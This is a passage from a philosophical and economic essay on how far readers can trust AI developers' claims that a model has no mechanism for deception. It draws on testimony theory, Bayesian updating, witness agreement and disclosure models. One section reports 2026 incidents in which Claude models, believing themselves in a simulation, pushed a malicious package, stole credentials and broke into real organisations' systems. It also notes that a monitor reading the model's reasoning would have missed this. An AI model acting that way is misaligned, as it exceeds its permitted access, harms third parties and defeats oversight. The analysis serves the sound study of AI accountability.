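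Moran anticipated part of this. On Schmitt's reading, he distinguished giving a reason from giving a good one, which requires the speaker to be sincere and to have taken proper care in forming the belief. That answers the charge that Moran made belief too easy, but it does not help the reader of the announcement, who wanted to find out whether an unknown developer is sincere and careful. Sometimes a statement without any assurance would be more useful. An engineer's email to a colleague, later found in court records, gives the reader no assurance because it was not addressed to them, but the engineer was also not trying to persuade customers.

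### When there is reason for suspicion

Goldman illustrates a defeater with a driver who sits in a parked car with her eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. She may well be justified in believing the descriptions until she opens her eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The blindfold is not evidence that the descriptions are false, but it takes away her reason for believing them. In the same way, evidence that a developer's tools miss most deceptive mechanisms would take away a reason to believe its claim that its model has none, without showing that the model has one.

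Theories of testimony largely agree that evidence of dishonesty can undermine a speaker's word. Hume gave a notorious liar no authority, and Fricker holds that a hearer who notices signs of duplicity may no longer presume sincerity. Burge thinks we are entitled to believe what we are told, but not when there are stronger reasons against believing it. Lackey would require positive reasons strong enough to outweigh the suspicion, and Moran holds that an insincere speaker gives no good reason for belief. None of these views would justify believing a developer that hid a failed test merely because it now says its new model is safe.

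Among the non-reductionists, Reid comes closest to resisting this conclusion. He thought that lies weaken the authority of human testimony without destroying it, and if even the greatest liars tell a hundred truths for every lie, a hearer might reasonably believe the next thing one of them says. But Reid also held that nobody lies without some temptation. Many of those hundred truths must therefore concern matters on which the liar had nothing to gain by lying, whereas a company launching a product does have something to gain. He also remarked that no sensible person would think of "taking a man's own word for his honesty", so by his reasoning a suspected developer could not clear its name with another announcement.

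Non-reductionists can better defend believing a developer when the only ground for suspicion is that it gains from being believed. Fricker distinguishes strong evidence of untrustworthiness from conditions that merely raise a question about it. In what she considers the best formulation of the default right to believe speakers, only strong evidence cancels that right. A commercial interest is not strong evidence, so a non-reductionist could hold that readers may believe an unknown company despite it. Hume would hesitate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions self-serving assertions as a case in which hearers have special reason to doubt. Reductionists and non-reductionists therefore agree about a developer with a history of deception but disagree about one with an ordinary business motive. The stricter answer seems better, at least for those who follow Burge. If hearers may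 believe speakers because lying needs a special motive, an obvious motive weakens the case for believing them.

A different objection comes from the literature on trust. Dormandy discusses a father who leaves his teenage daughter in charge of the house for the weekend. He thinks she may well wreck it, but he hopes the experience will make her more trustworthy. A regulator might give a suspected developer another chance for the same reason. But the father's hope doesn't give him a reason to believe that his daughter will take care of the house, and the regulator would have no more reason than before to believe the developer's report.

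Suspicion also depends on what the source is saying. Fricker notes that people who are notoriously inaccurate about many things can still be right about what they had for breakfast. Similarly, a developer that often hides failures may be quite believable when it announces a new one, since its usual motive would have led it to keep quiet.

### A novice choosing between experts

Most readers will look for help from people who understand the subject, and may find that those people disagree. Suppose an independent researcher reads the announcement and says the developer's tools would have missed most mechanisms for deception. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that laypeople can rely on experts only blindly, because they lack the experts' reasons. Goldman replied that a novice can have reasons for thinking one expert's reasons are better than another's. He listed five sources of evidence: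 the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) agrees that novices should not expect to settle the technical question themselves, but is sceptical of Goldman's alternative.

A lay reader can seldom judge the arguments directly, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only experts can tell whether they are true. But the reader can see which points get answered. If the critic answers everything the developer says, and the developer never responds to the point about missed mechanisms, that is some sign that the critic knows more. Quick, polished answers are a much weaker sign, because coaching can produce them, and a large company can afford a lot of coaching. Often there will be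 no exchange to follow, since nobody outside the developer has enough access to dispute the details.

Agreement from other experts may add no evidence. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds nothing, however many of them there are. A second expert's agreement is further evidence only if that expert was more likely to agree with the first when the claim was true than when it was false. This might be because the second expert ran a separate experiment or looked hard for flaws in the first expert's reasons. An academic who simply repeats the developer's announcement is like one of the guru's followers, and the model's own "no" may be no different. An outside team that searched the model with its own tools would add a good deal of evidence. A reviewer who sees only the company's account, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's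 risk report, can look for flaws in the reasoning but has no separate measurements to compare with the company's.

Credentials are easy to look up. On Goldman's account, they show that a certifying institution was satisfied with someone's grasp of the methods and facts it considers fundamental. This is strong evidence of expertise in astronomy. In interpretability, where researchers still disagree about the methods, a doctorate or a job at a famous laboratory is weaker evidence that a researcher's search would have found a hidden mechanism. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes, who seriously doubted the expertise of mental health professionals despite their many credentials. Credentials are also evidence of ability rather than candour, which is what concerns a reader who suspects the developer.

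A novice can also find out fairly easily what interests an expert has, and these can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Friedberg and colleagues compared published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the studies with nonprofit sponsors, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap could have arisen without anyone lying, because companies might have sponsored the studies most likely to succeed. A reader should count the developer's interest against its report, but should also consider the interests of the critic, who may be promoting a rival method. Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares, because they make agreement within the field less informative. Researchers competing for funds may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders. Interpretability researchers at both developers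 and universities have a reason to do this, because they need funders to believe that the methods work.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of whether to trust an expert. A novice normally cannot tell whether an expert's past answers were right, but can sometimes check them later. Ordinary people today cannot say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there that day will be able to see. Car owners who cannot diagnose a fault can still tell whether the car runs after the repair. An interpretability team could build a similar record by checking its predictions against computer logs, or by finding goals that other researchers had planted in a model.

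"We found no mechanism for deception" is a poor way to build such a record. If the model is caught deceiving people, readers will learn that the announcement gave false comfort, but if it appears honest for years, they won't know whether it was honest or nobody noticed its deception. The claim could also be a correct guess, since the question has only two possible answers. Goldman points out that experts impress novices by doing things that guesswork would almost certainly fail to do, such as landing a spacecraft on the moon or choosing the right medicine from tens of thousands. A developer that declared all its models free of such mechanisms without looking inside them would be right as long as none of them had one.

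## How far reports from untrusted sources should move belief

A reader who isn't justified in fully believing a report may still become a little more confident in its claims. How much more depends on how likely the source is to be honest, and the report itself is evidence about that. The reader therefore has to revise their opinions of the model and the developer together.

### One report from a developer of unknown honesty

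Suppose, using illustrative figures throughout, that a reader assigns a probability of 0.5 to the new model being safe, meaning that it has no mechanism for deceiving users. The reader also assigns a probability of 0.5 to the developer being honest, and treats the two as independent. If the model is safe, any developer will announce that it found no such mechanism (an all-clear) with probability 0.95. If the model is unsafe, an honest developer will still issue an all-clear with probability 0.3, because its tools miss some mechanisms. A dishonest developer will issue one with probability 0.95, because it makes the same announcement whatever its researchers find.

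| Model | Developer | Probability before the report | Probability of an all-clear in this case | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Honest | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.2375 |
| Safe | Dishonest | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.2375 |
| Unsafe | Honest | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.0750 |
| Unsafe | Dishonest | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.2375 |

The products add up to 0.7875, the overall probability of an all-clear. The two rows with a safe model contribute 0.475 of that, so after an all-clear the probability that the model is safe is 0.475 ÷ 0.7875, or about 0.60. The two rows with an honest developer contribute 0.3125, so the probability that the developer is honest falls to about 0.40.

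An all-clear makes the reader more confident in the model but less confident in the developer, even though nobody has caught the developer lying. Honest developers sometimes find a mechanism and report it, so they issue all-clears only 62.5% of the time, while dishonest developers issue them 95% of the time. An unwelcome finding raises the probability that the developer is honest from 0.5 to about 0.88, because honest developers report one 37.5% of the time, 7.5 times as often as dishonest developers (5%).

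Repeated all-clears lower the reader's trust in the developer. Suppose the developer issues one for a second model, which the reader again thought had a 50% chance of being safe. The probability that this model is safe rises only to 0.58, and the probability that the developer is honest drops to 0.30. An honest developer whose models are all safe would lose trust in the same way, because the reader cannot tell it from a dishonest one.

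Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, give a general account of this kind of reasoning. Their receiver doubts the source's description of how it produced its evidence, and mixes that description with a rival one:

likelihood used = τ × (likelihood on the stated description) + (1 − τ) × (likelihood on the rival description)

Here τ is the receiver's degree of trust, which is 0.5 in the example. Under the stated description, the developer is honest and gives an all-clear with probability 0.95 if the model is safe and 0.3 if it is unsafe. Under the rival description, the developer is dishonest and gives an all-clear with probability 0.95 in either case. When the report arrives, the receiver shifts weight towards the description under which it was more likely, then averages the two conclusions. An all-clear would put the probability of safety at 0.76 if the developer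 were certainly honest and leave it at 0.5 if the developer were certainly dishonest. The new weights are 0.40 for honest and 0.60 for dishonest, so the average is 0.60, the same answer as before.

A receiver who fully trusts the source needs only the ratio between the likelihoods, but a doubtful receiver also needs their absolute size. Suppose the developer describes a strict test that only 9.5% of safe models and 3% of unsafe ones would pass, and announces that its model passed. The ratio is still 0.95 to 0.3, so a trusting reader would again arrive at 0.76. A reader who began with even odds on the developer's honesty would put the probability of safety at only 0.52 and of honesty at 0.06, because a dishonest company would routinely announce a pass that an honest one could rarely report. A claim to have passed a very strict test can therefore persuade a doubtful reader less than a claim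 to have passed an ordinary one. Noor and Yang's example is an email in which a work acquaintance asks for money, a request so improbable that the recipient begins to suspect a scam. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which making a signal rarer while keeping the ratio the same changed people's average conclusions.

Readers with different starting points will also judge the developer differently. Someone who began 90% confident that the model was safe would end at 93% and put the developer's honesty at 0.48. Someone who began at 10% would end at 14% and put it at 0.28. The second reader will then give less weight to the next announcement, so the two may go on disagreeing for a long time. Noor and Yang show that even people who always follow Bayes' rule can develop a form of confirmation bias this way. The effect matters most when nobody finds out whether the source was right. Von Sydow,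 Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, distinguish models in which people judge a source by outcomes from models in which they judge it by what they already believe. The second kind is closer to the situation of people reading interpretability reports, who rarely see an outcome.

### Admissions against interest

American evidence law has a rule based on a similar idea. Courts generally exclude statements made outside court, but Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(3) makes an exception for statements against interest, which are so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made them only if they believed them. If the statement exposes the speaker to criminal liability and a party offers it in a criminal case, the rule also requires circumstances that clearly support the statement.

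A confession often mixes damaging remarks with others that are neutral or helpful to the person confessing. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court decided that the hearsay exception for statements against interest covers only the damaging remarks. The Court accepted that even people who are not especially honest seldom incriminate themselves falsely, but saw no reason to believe the rest of what they say on that account. It wrote that "one of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth", and that self-incriminating truths are especially persuasive.

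The calculation above seems to conflict with the court's view, because in it an unwelcome finding raises the probability that the developer is honest in general, and with it the credibility of everything the developer says next. After one unwelcome finding, a developer's all-clear for a new model raises the probability that the model is safe from 0.5 to 0.72, compared with 0.60 for a developer that has published no such finding. But the calculation assumed that dishonest developers publish unwelcome findings only 5% of the time, which may be true only until they notice that readers reward admissions.

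A strategic developer could exploit the reward by publishing faults that do it little harm. It might admit that an old model flattered users too much, then use the credit for candour to support a false all-clear for its new model. If dishonest developers publish such minor faults as often as honest ones, the admission is no evidence about honesty, and the next all-clear should move readers' belief only to 0.60. Readers who still move to 0.72 make the mistake the court warned against. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) analyses this incentive. In it, a source whose motives are uncertain gains credibility by being consistently accurate and may, in some situations, do best by eventually using that credibility to deceive.

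An admission therefore deserves more credit the more it damages the source, and more if the source could have avoided making it. A developer that discloses a serious failure it could have kept secret gives better evidence of its honesty than one that confesses to what a journalist is about to publish. Even a damaging admission may be one the developer picked from several true but damaging findings because it looked the least bad.

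### Anthropic's account of its models' break-ins

Anthropic's 2026 disclosures about its models' unauthorised access to other organisations' systems contain both damaging admissions and favourable remarks. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes security exercises in which the company told Claude models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.

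This was a damaging thing for a company to say about its product, and Anthropic might have been able to say nothing. By the time of the announcement, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Other circumstances gave Anthropic less to lose by disclosing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) noted that Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had accessed the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's disclosure came nine days before Anthropic's, so customers were probably already asking other developers whether their models had done the same. Anthropic had also begun notifying the affected organisations three days before it published, and they could have gone public themselves.

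A reader might allow for these circumstances by raising the probability that a dishonest company would have made the same disclosure. If that probability is 0.2 instead of 0.05, and the example's other figures stay the same, the disclosure raises the probability that the company is honest from 0.5 to 0.65 rather than to 0.88. Bad news that comes from someone else is not evidence of the developer's honesty. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident involving Mythos 5, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had reported from its own testing on 4 August.

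The July announcement also included several remarks in the company's favour. Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay mainly with the test set-up. It said that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of a simulation, and that its most recent model had stopped when it realised that its target was real. By the court's reasoning in *Williamson*, the admission of three break-ins gave readers no extra reason to believe these remarks.

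Readers would have done well to be cautious, because Anthropic later withdrew much of the favourable account. In its fuller assessment, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had acted recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the most recent model's session, it continued the attack in most of the replays, so its decision to stop may have been luck. These corrections were also admissions against interest, detailed enough to embarrass the company a second time, so they are decent evidence that Anthropic will publish conclusions it dislikes. However, METR was already going to investigate, so someone else was more likely to correct the July account if Anthropic did not.

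An honest source can still search poorly. Admitting that its first search missed an incident may make Anthropic look more honest, but the omission is also a reason to expect its searches to miss things. In the example, an honest developer has a 0.3 probability of issuing an all-clear for an unsafe model. Suppose an admission raises the reader's probability that a developer is honest to 0.88 but also persuades the reader that the 0.3 should be 0.5. The next all-clear would then raise the probability that the model is safe to 0.63, instead of the 0.72 it would reach if the reader's opinion of the tools had not changed. That is only slightly higher than the 0.60 for a developer that had admitted nothing.

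Anthropic's second, much wider search gives some information about how often its searches miss incidents. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review, and this process found all four known incidents again. If it had missed one, the search would have deserved little confidence. But Anthropic knew about those four when it designed the search, and it could have missed a fifth that left different traces.

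### When several reports agree

If one doubtful report moves belief only a little, several that agree might move it further. The philosopher C. I. Lewis described this idea in 1946, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. He imagined a number of rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report may add little, and the story may have been improbable to begin with, yet together the reports can make it highly probable. There are so many false stories the witnesses could have told that they would be very unlikely to tell the same one by chance.

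Lewis added that agreement helps only if each report has some credibility of its own, however slight. His example was a novel, whose events may fit together perfectly without being any more likely to have happened. Laurence BonJour rejected this condition in 1985. In a passage quoted in Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, BonJour argued that if the witnesses are really independent, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if all of them are known to be habitual liars.

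Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that Lewis was right, given a particular definition of independence. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, sets out the result for a claim *A* and two reports of it, *E*₁ and *E*₂. The witnesses have no individual credibility, which means that hearing either one alone leaves the probability of *A* where it was:

P(*A* | *E*₁) = P(*A*) and P(*A* | *E*₂) = P(*A*)

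Provided that *A* is neither certain nor impossible, Bayes' theorem implies that each report is exactly as probable if *A* is false as if it is true. Its likelihood ratio is therefore one. The reports are also conditionally independent. Once it is settled whether *A* is true, learning that one witness asserted it does not change the probability that the other did. Under this assumption, the likelihood ratio for the pair is the product of the separate ratios:

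P(*E*₁ and *E*₂ | *A*) ÷ P(*E*₁ and *E*₂ | not *A*) = 1 × 1 = 1

The two reports together leave the probability of *A* unchanged, and further witnesses of the same kind only multiply the result by one again.

By the same multiplication, reports that agree can together move belief a lot, even if each has only a little credibility. The developer's all-clear in the earlier example has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.625, or 1.52. Suppose five outside teams, each as doubtful as the developer, examine the model and all issue all-clears. If each team's honesty and tool errors are independent of the other teams', the combined ratio is about 8.1, and a reader who started at 0.5 should move to 0.89.

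BonJour's side of the argument still has some intuitive appeal. Roche's *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification* describes a crime with ten suspects, where several witnesses independently accuse Smith and each witness is as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. Smith is probably guilty, as seems obvious, but these witnesses each have some individual credibility, because a single accusation raises the probability of his guilt from 0.1 to 0.5. A witness with no individual credibility would have to be nine times as likely to lie as to tell the truth. Two such witnesses might well agree, but their agreement would more likely come from matching lies than from two honest accusations.

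### What independence has to mean

Huemer later changed his mind about how much the theorem showed. Huemer (2007), in *Weak bayesian coherentism*, derived a general condition under which two sources without individual credibility can still support a claim by agreeing. His later summary of the debate, *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, states it as

P(*E*₂ | *E*₁, *A*) > P(*E*₂ | *E*₁, not *A*)

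Goldman applied the same test to a second expert, whose agreement must be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. This rules out a witness who just asks the other what to say, which is why independence was required. Unlike conditional independence, the test allows the witnesses' honesty to be linked.

An invented example shows the difference this makes. Suppose a question has ten equally likely answers, such as which of ten parts of a network contains a planted behaviour. With probability 0.1, both witnesses tell the truth. Otherwise both lie, and each independently names one of the nine wrong answers at random. If only one witness has spoken, the answer they named still has a probability of 0.1. Now suppose both have spoken and they agree. The probability that both would tell the truth was 0.1, and the probability that both would lie and name the same wrong answer was 0.9 ×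 1/9, which is also 0.1. These two explanations are equally likely, so the shared answer now has a probability of 0.5.

If the liars coordinate, agreement no longer makes the shared answer more likely to be true. They lie with probability 0.9 and always agree when they do, so an honest pair accounts for only a tenth of all agreements, and the probability that the shared answer is true stays at 0.1. The table adds two variations.

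| How the two witnesses are related | Probability of an answer after one report | Probability after two agreeing reports |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest (0.1), or both lying separately (0.9) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Both honest (0.1), or both telling the same lie (0.9) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Each honest with probability 0.1, regardless of the other | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Both reliable (0.1), or both guessing among all ten answers (0.9) | 0.19 | 0.57 |

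The third row shows the case in Huemer's original theorem. The fourth follows a model by Erik Olsson, also presented by Poston, in which unreliable witnesses pick answers at random and are sometimes right by luck. There, a single report has some credibility unless the receiver is certain that the witnesses are unreliable. In the first row, agreement can raise belief without individual credibility only because the liars always avoid the true answer, which exactly cancels the value of a single honest report.

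Agreement can even overcome a bad reputation, as BonJour suggested. If the witnesses in the first row have only a 0.05 probability of being honest, one report lowers the probability of the answer it names from 0.1 to 0.05, but two agreeing reports raise it to 0.32. The receiver must still have good reason to think the liars did not coordinate. Similarly, a review of Olsson's book *Against Coherence* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that Huemer's condition allows agreement to count but is no easier for defenders of coherence to justify than the assumptions it replaces.

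Liars may also agree without coordinating. Olsson and Shogenji (2004), in *Can we trust our memories?*, found that Lewis's hopes for agreement depend on the Principle of Indifference, which treats alternatives as equally probable when there is no reason to favour any. Lies are often less evenly spread, and Roche notes that agreement would be unsurprising among witnesses who all had a strong reason to accuse Smith. Suppose one of the ten answers is the most flattering, and each liar independently gives it half the time when that answer is wrong. If both witnesses give it, its probability falls from 0.1 to about 0.05. Competing AI developers may have no contact and still share a motive to call their models safe.

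How much agreement between reports counts also depends on the number of possible answers. Whether a model has a mechanism for deception is a yes-or-no question, so two liars will always give the same answer. Several reports that a model is safe, each with no credibility on its own, could not gain any merely by matching. A more detailed report gives false witnesses more chances to contradict each other. Duddy (2013), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, showed that the impossibility results do not apply when the testimonies agree on incidental details. If two teams that have never met both say that a model is safe, their agreement may mean little. If both also mention the same odd circuit that activates on dates written in Roman numerals, their agreement is hard to explain unless both really examined the model or one copied the other.

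Another reply to the theorem, from Poston, is that agreement between reports can change how much weight each one deserves. Poston once saw a strange shadow in the bedroom of a son who was about two, and dismissed it. The boy later said something like "snake", apparently in play, and a few days afterwards his six-year-old sister said "Oh, it's a snake". Poston had given no weight to any of these events alone, but together they prompted a search that turned up a snake. Poston accepts Huemer's mathematics but denies that the reports had to move anyone's belief before they agreed. A person who learns that the reports fit together may reasonably stop treating them as noise.

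Critics answer that an ideal reasoner would have become very slightly more confident in the snake after each event, which is all the theorem requires. Poston replies that a rational person need not have done so, and compares the case to a coin that everyone takes to be fair until it lands heads 723 times in 1,000 tosses. Someone completely certain that the coin was fair could never learn otherwise by Bayes' rule, so Poston argues that there must be some other rational way to start doubting what one was certain of. Poston's *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (2021) uses a method that scores explanations by how well they fit the evidence and each other. With a single report from an unknown witness, "truthful" and "misleading" score equally, but several reports can favour the truthful explanation.

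These replies show that someone who first dismissed a set of reports can have good reason to take them seriously later. The replies are less useful when a reader already has another explanation for why the reports agree. There was no such explanation for why a shadow and two small children would both suggest a snake. When the reports come from a company and its own product, a reader will naturally wonder whether one party arranged the agreement, and reconsidering that question could just as well make the reports less credible.

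### The developer and its model as two witnesses

To find out what the model's denial adds to the developer's announcement, a reader can ask how likely the model was to say no, given that the developer had already issued its all-clear:

P(model says no | announcement, safe) ÷ P(model says no | announcement, unsafe)

Multiplying this ratio by the ratio for the announcement gives the ratio for the two statements together, whether or not they are independent. Suppose the developer has trained the model to deny having such a mechanism, and it does so 99% of the time whether or not the mechanism exists. The ratio is then one, so the model's denial leaves the reader at 0.60, where the announcement had already moved them. In terms of the ten-answer case, the developer is the source of both witnesses and can make them tell the same lie.

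The developer does not have to intend this. Training a model to describe itself as helpful and honest may also make it more likely to deny that it deceives people. If this training is not completely effective, a denial may still be weak evidence of safety. For example, if an unsafe model would deny it 90% of the time, a denial raises the probability of safety from 0.60 to just under 0.63. An admission would be much more informative. On the same figures, an unsafe model is ten times as likely as a safe one to admit deception, so an admission would lower the probability of safety to 0.13.

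A developer can also raise belief in its model's safety only so far by publishing more reports, because they all have the same author. Suppose it publishes five all-clears for the same model, each using a different method. If the developer is honest, five tools that fail independently would almost never all miss a mechanism. But a dishonest developer would publish five all-clears as readily as one. A reader who began with even odds on both safety and honesty would end with a 0.67 probability of safety, and more studies from this developer could never raise it above two-thirds. Five outside teams, each as doubtful as the developer, took the same reader to 0.89. A long, consistent system card can therefore reassure a reader about mistakes in individual methods, but it does little to show that the company that wrote it is honest.

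A model can also influence what its developer reports. When Anthropic said in July that its models had believed they were in a simulation, it was relying mostly on the models' reasoning text. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Readers seemed to have the company's own judgement as well as the reasoning text, but the company had repeated the model's testimony with its own authority, so the two should have counted as one report.

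Anthropic gave separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each of the model's actions during the incident, one at a time and without the preceding context. The copies judged that 79% of these outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of a real system in the outputs of only about 1% of its actions. Even a copy of the same model could therefore give different evidence when it did not see the original's reasoning. A monitoring system that Anthropic tested was meant to provide an independent check, but it would have missed the incident because it read the model's reasoning and accepted the claim that everything was simulated.

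Whether two reports are independent may depend on what the reader doubts. Anthropic's researchers used both a natural language autoencoder and a template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. Anthropic treats agreement between the two tools on a concept as meaningful evidence. This is reasonable for a reader who trusts the company but doubts its tools, since the tools work differently and may make different mistakes. A reader who distrusts the company has only one source, because Anthropic ran both tools and reported both results.

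## What a source can hide by choosing what to show

A company that runs every tool and writes every report can mislead its readers without lying. Suppose the developer in the example uses five methods to look for a mechanism for deception. Four find one, but the launch document describes only the fifth, which did not. This is selective disclosure, which means reporting true findings chosen because they favour the source. It often succeeds because real audiences seldom know as much about the source's evidence as the audiences in early economic models, which suggested that it should fail against sceptics.

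### Why silence can give a source away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) study sellers who know how good their product is and can either prove it or keep quiet. In Milgrom's model, buyers expect that anything a salesman withholds is unfavourable.

In a hypothetical case, a developer has run an agreed safety test on its model. Scores range from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and each is equally likely. The developer can publish the score with proof or say nothing, but it cannot publish a false score. Readers rate the model at the score they expect it to have. If developers never published their scores, readers would expect a 3, the average.

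1. A developer with a 4 or a 5 publishes, because readers would otherwise rate its model at 3.
2. Readers realise that a silent developer must have a 3 or less, so they now take silence to mean 2 on average. A developer with a 3 therefore publishes too.
3. Silence now means a 1 or a 2, or 1.5 on average, so a developer with a 2 publishes.
4. Only a developer with a 1 has nothing to gain by publishing, and readers can work out its score from its silence.

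Economists call this process unravelling. It works even on a developer that readers distrust, since the only motive it requires of the developer is a wish to look good. But readers must be able to verify what the developer publishes, know that the developer has a score, and be suspicious enough if the developer withholds it.

Without verification, the developer's statements are what economists call cheap talk, because the developer can make them freely and nobody can check them. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard analysis in 1982. In a simple version, a model's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The reader wants an accurate estimate, and the developer wants the reader's estimate to be 0.1 higher than the truth. The developer cannot credibly announce the exact number, because it would exaggerate and the reader would allow for that. It can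 credibly convey only whether the number is below or above 0.3. The reader estimates 0.15 after hearing "below" and 0.65 after hearing "above". A developer whose number is exactly 0.3 would like the reader to estimate 0.4, which is halfway between the two estimates, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Developers with lower numbers do better by saying "below", and those with higher numbers do better by saying "above".

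If the developer wants an estimate at least 0.25 above the truth, nothing it says conveys any information. This applies to a company that wants to look as safe as possible, whatever the facts. Its unverifiable claim of safety can change readers' beliefs only if they think the company might be honest or would lose something by lying.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that verification is not enough if readers don't know what information a source has. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the developer in the invented case ran the test. Its silence may then mean that it has no score, so readers judge it less harshly. The stable outcome is that developers publish a 3, 4 or 5 and withhold a 1 or 2, and readers rate a silent developer's model at about 2.6. A developer with a 1 gets a much higher rating than it deserves, and one that never ran the test gets a slightly lower rating because others hide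 bad scores. If readers were 90% sure that the test had taken place, only a developer with a 1 would withhold its score, and readers would rate a silent developer's model at about 1.7.

Readers of an interpretability report usually can't tell what evidence was left out. They know that a large developer has a research team, but not which tools the team tried, on which layers or with which prompts. Readers who see a redaction at least know that something was withheld. Similarly, if a company's last four system cards had a section on internal evidence and the fifth has none, readers can reasonably ask why. But they can't be suspicious that a particular probe is missing if they have never heard of it.

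Readers may also be too generous to a source when they know it has evidence it hasn't shown. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory game in which a sender held private information and could disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and their expectations were right on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

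In the invented case, the unravelling stops even if readers are only fairly slightly too trusting. If they rate a silent developer's model at 2.2, developers whose models are a 1 or a 2 gain by staying silent, although the true average for silent developers is 1.5. Feedback could correct such errors in the laboratory, but people who read about a model's internals rarely find out what a developer left out.

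### Choosing what to investigate

In these models, the source already has its evidence and decides what to pass on. Hedlund, an economist, contrasts them with work on Bayesian persuasion, where the source initially knows no more than the receiver, chooses what evidence to generate, and commits to revealing all of it. The source still has a good deal of power even with this commitment to full disclosure.

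In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) give the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts. Both the prosecutor and the judge know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The law obliges the prosecutor to report the full outcome of his investigation, but he decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness.

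His best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones. Each of them has a probability of exactly 0.5 of being guilty, so the judge convicts all 60.

| Investigation | Guilty people convicted (of 30) | Innocent people convicted (of 70) | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
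| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| One that reveals the truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's best | 30 | 30 | 70 |

The judge makes no mistake in her reasoning. She knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why, and he reports every result truthfully. Yet she convicts twice as many people as are guilty, and she gets no more verdicts right than she would have without the investigation. Under Bayes' rule, her beliefs only have to average out to the 30% probability of guilt she started with, and they do. In 60% of cases she ends up thinking the defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, and in the other 40% she ends up at zero.

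A developer could design a search of its own model in the same way. Suppose a regulator thinks that half of all new models are safe, and allows a release if the probability of safety reaches 0.8. To get as many models released as possible, the developer would use a search that clears every safe model and a quarter of the unsafe ones. This could also happen without anyone planning it, if the company keeps using methods that seldom find problems.

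The regulator can respond by requiring a higher probability that the model is safe. If it required 0.95, the developer's best search could clear only about one in 19 unsafe models. This would reduce the developer's advantage but not remove it. Robertson finds that the prosecutor still gains when the judge is extremely averse to convicting innocent people, as long as he does not underestimate that aversion. A judge who insisted on a 0.9 probability of guilt would still convict about 33 people out of 100, slightly more than the 30 who are guilty.

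Unlike readers of interpretability reports, the judge also knows how often the investigation incriminates the innocent. Readers of the fabrication finding, for example, have no error rate. Readers also cannot be sure that the source will keep its promise to report whatever it finds. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models this uncertainty with a supposedly independent institution whose report the interested party may have dictated. The audience cannot tell whether it did. An interpretability team employed by the developer is an institution of this type.

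### Several true explanations of one decision

A provider of explanations may have even more freedom, because several explanations of the same decision can be equally defensible. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) examined explanations that a separate method computes after a model has made a decision about one person. For example, a bank might tell a rejected loan applicant that his low income counted against him, or that he would have got the loan if he had earned 10,000 euros more.

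Their argument starts from the interests of the provider and the recipient of an explanation. In a cooperative setting, both want the most revealing explanation they can get, as when engineers look for a bug or a company supplies doctors with a tool for detecting skin cancer. In an adversarial setting, their interests conflict. The bank knows that a rejected applicant may use its explanation to challenge the decision, so it has reason to prefer an explanation that is hard to contest.

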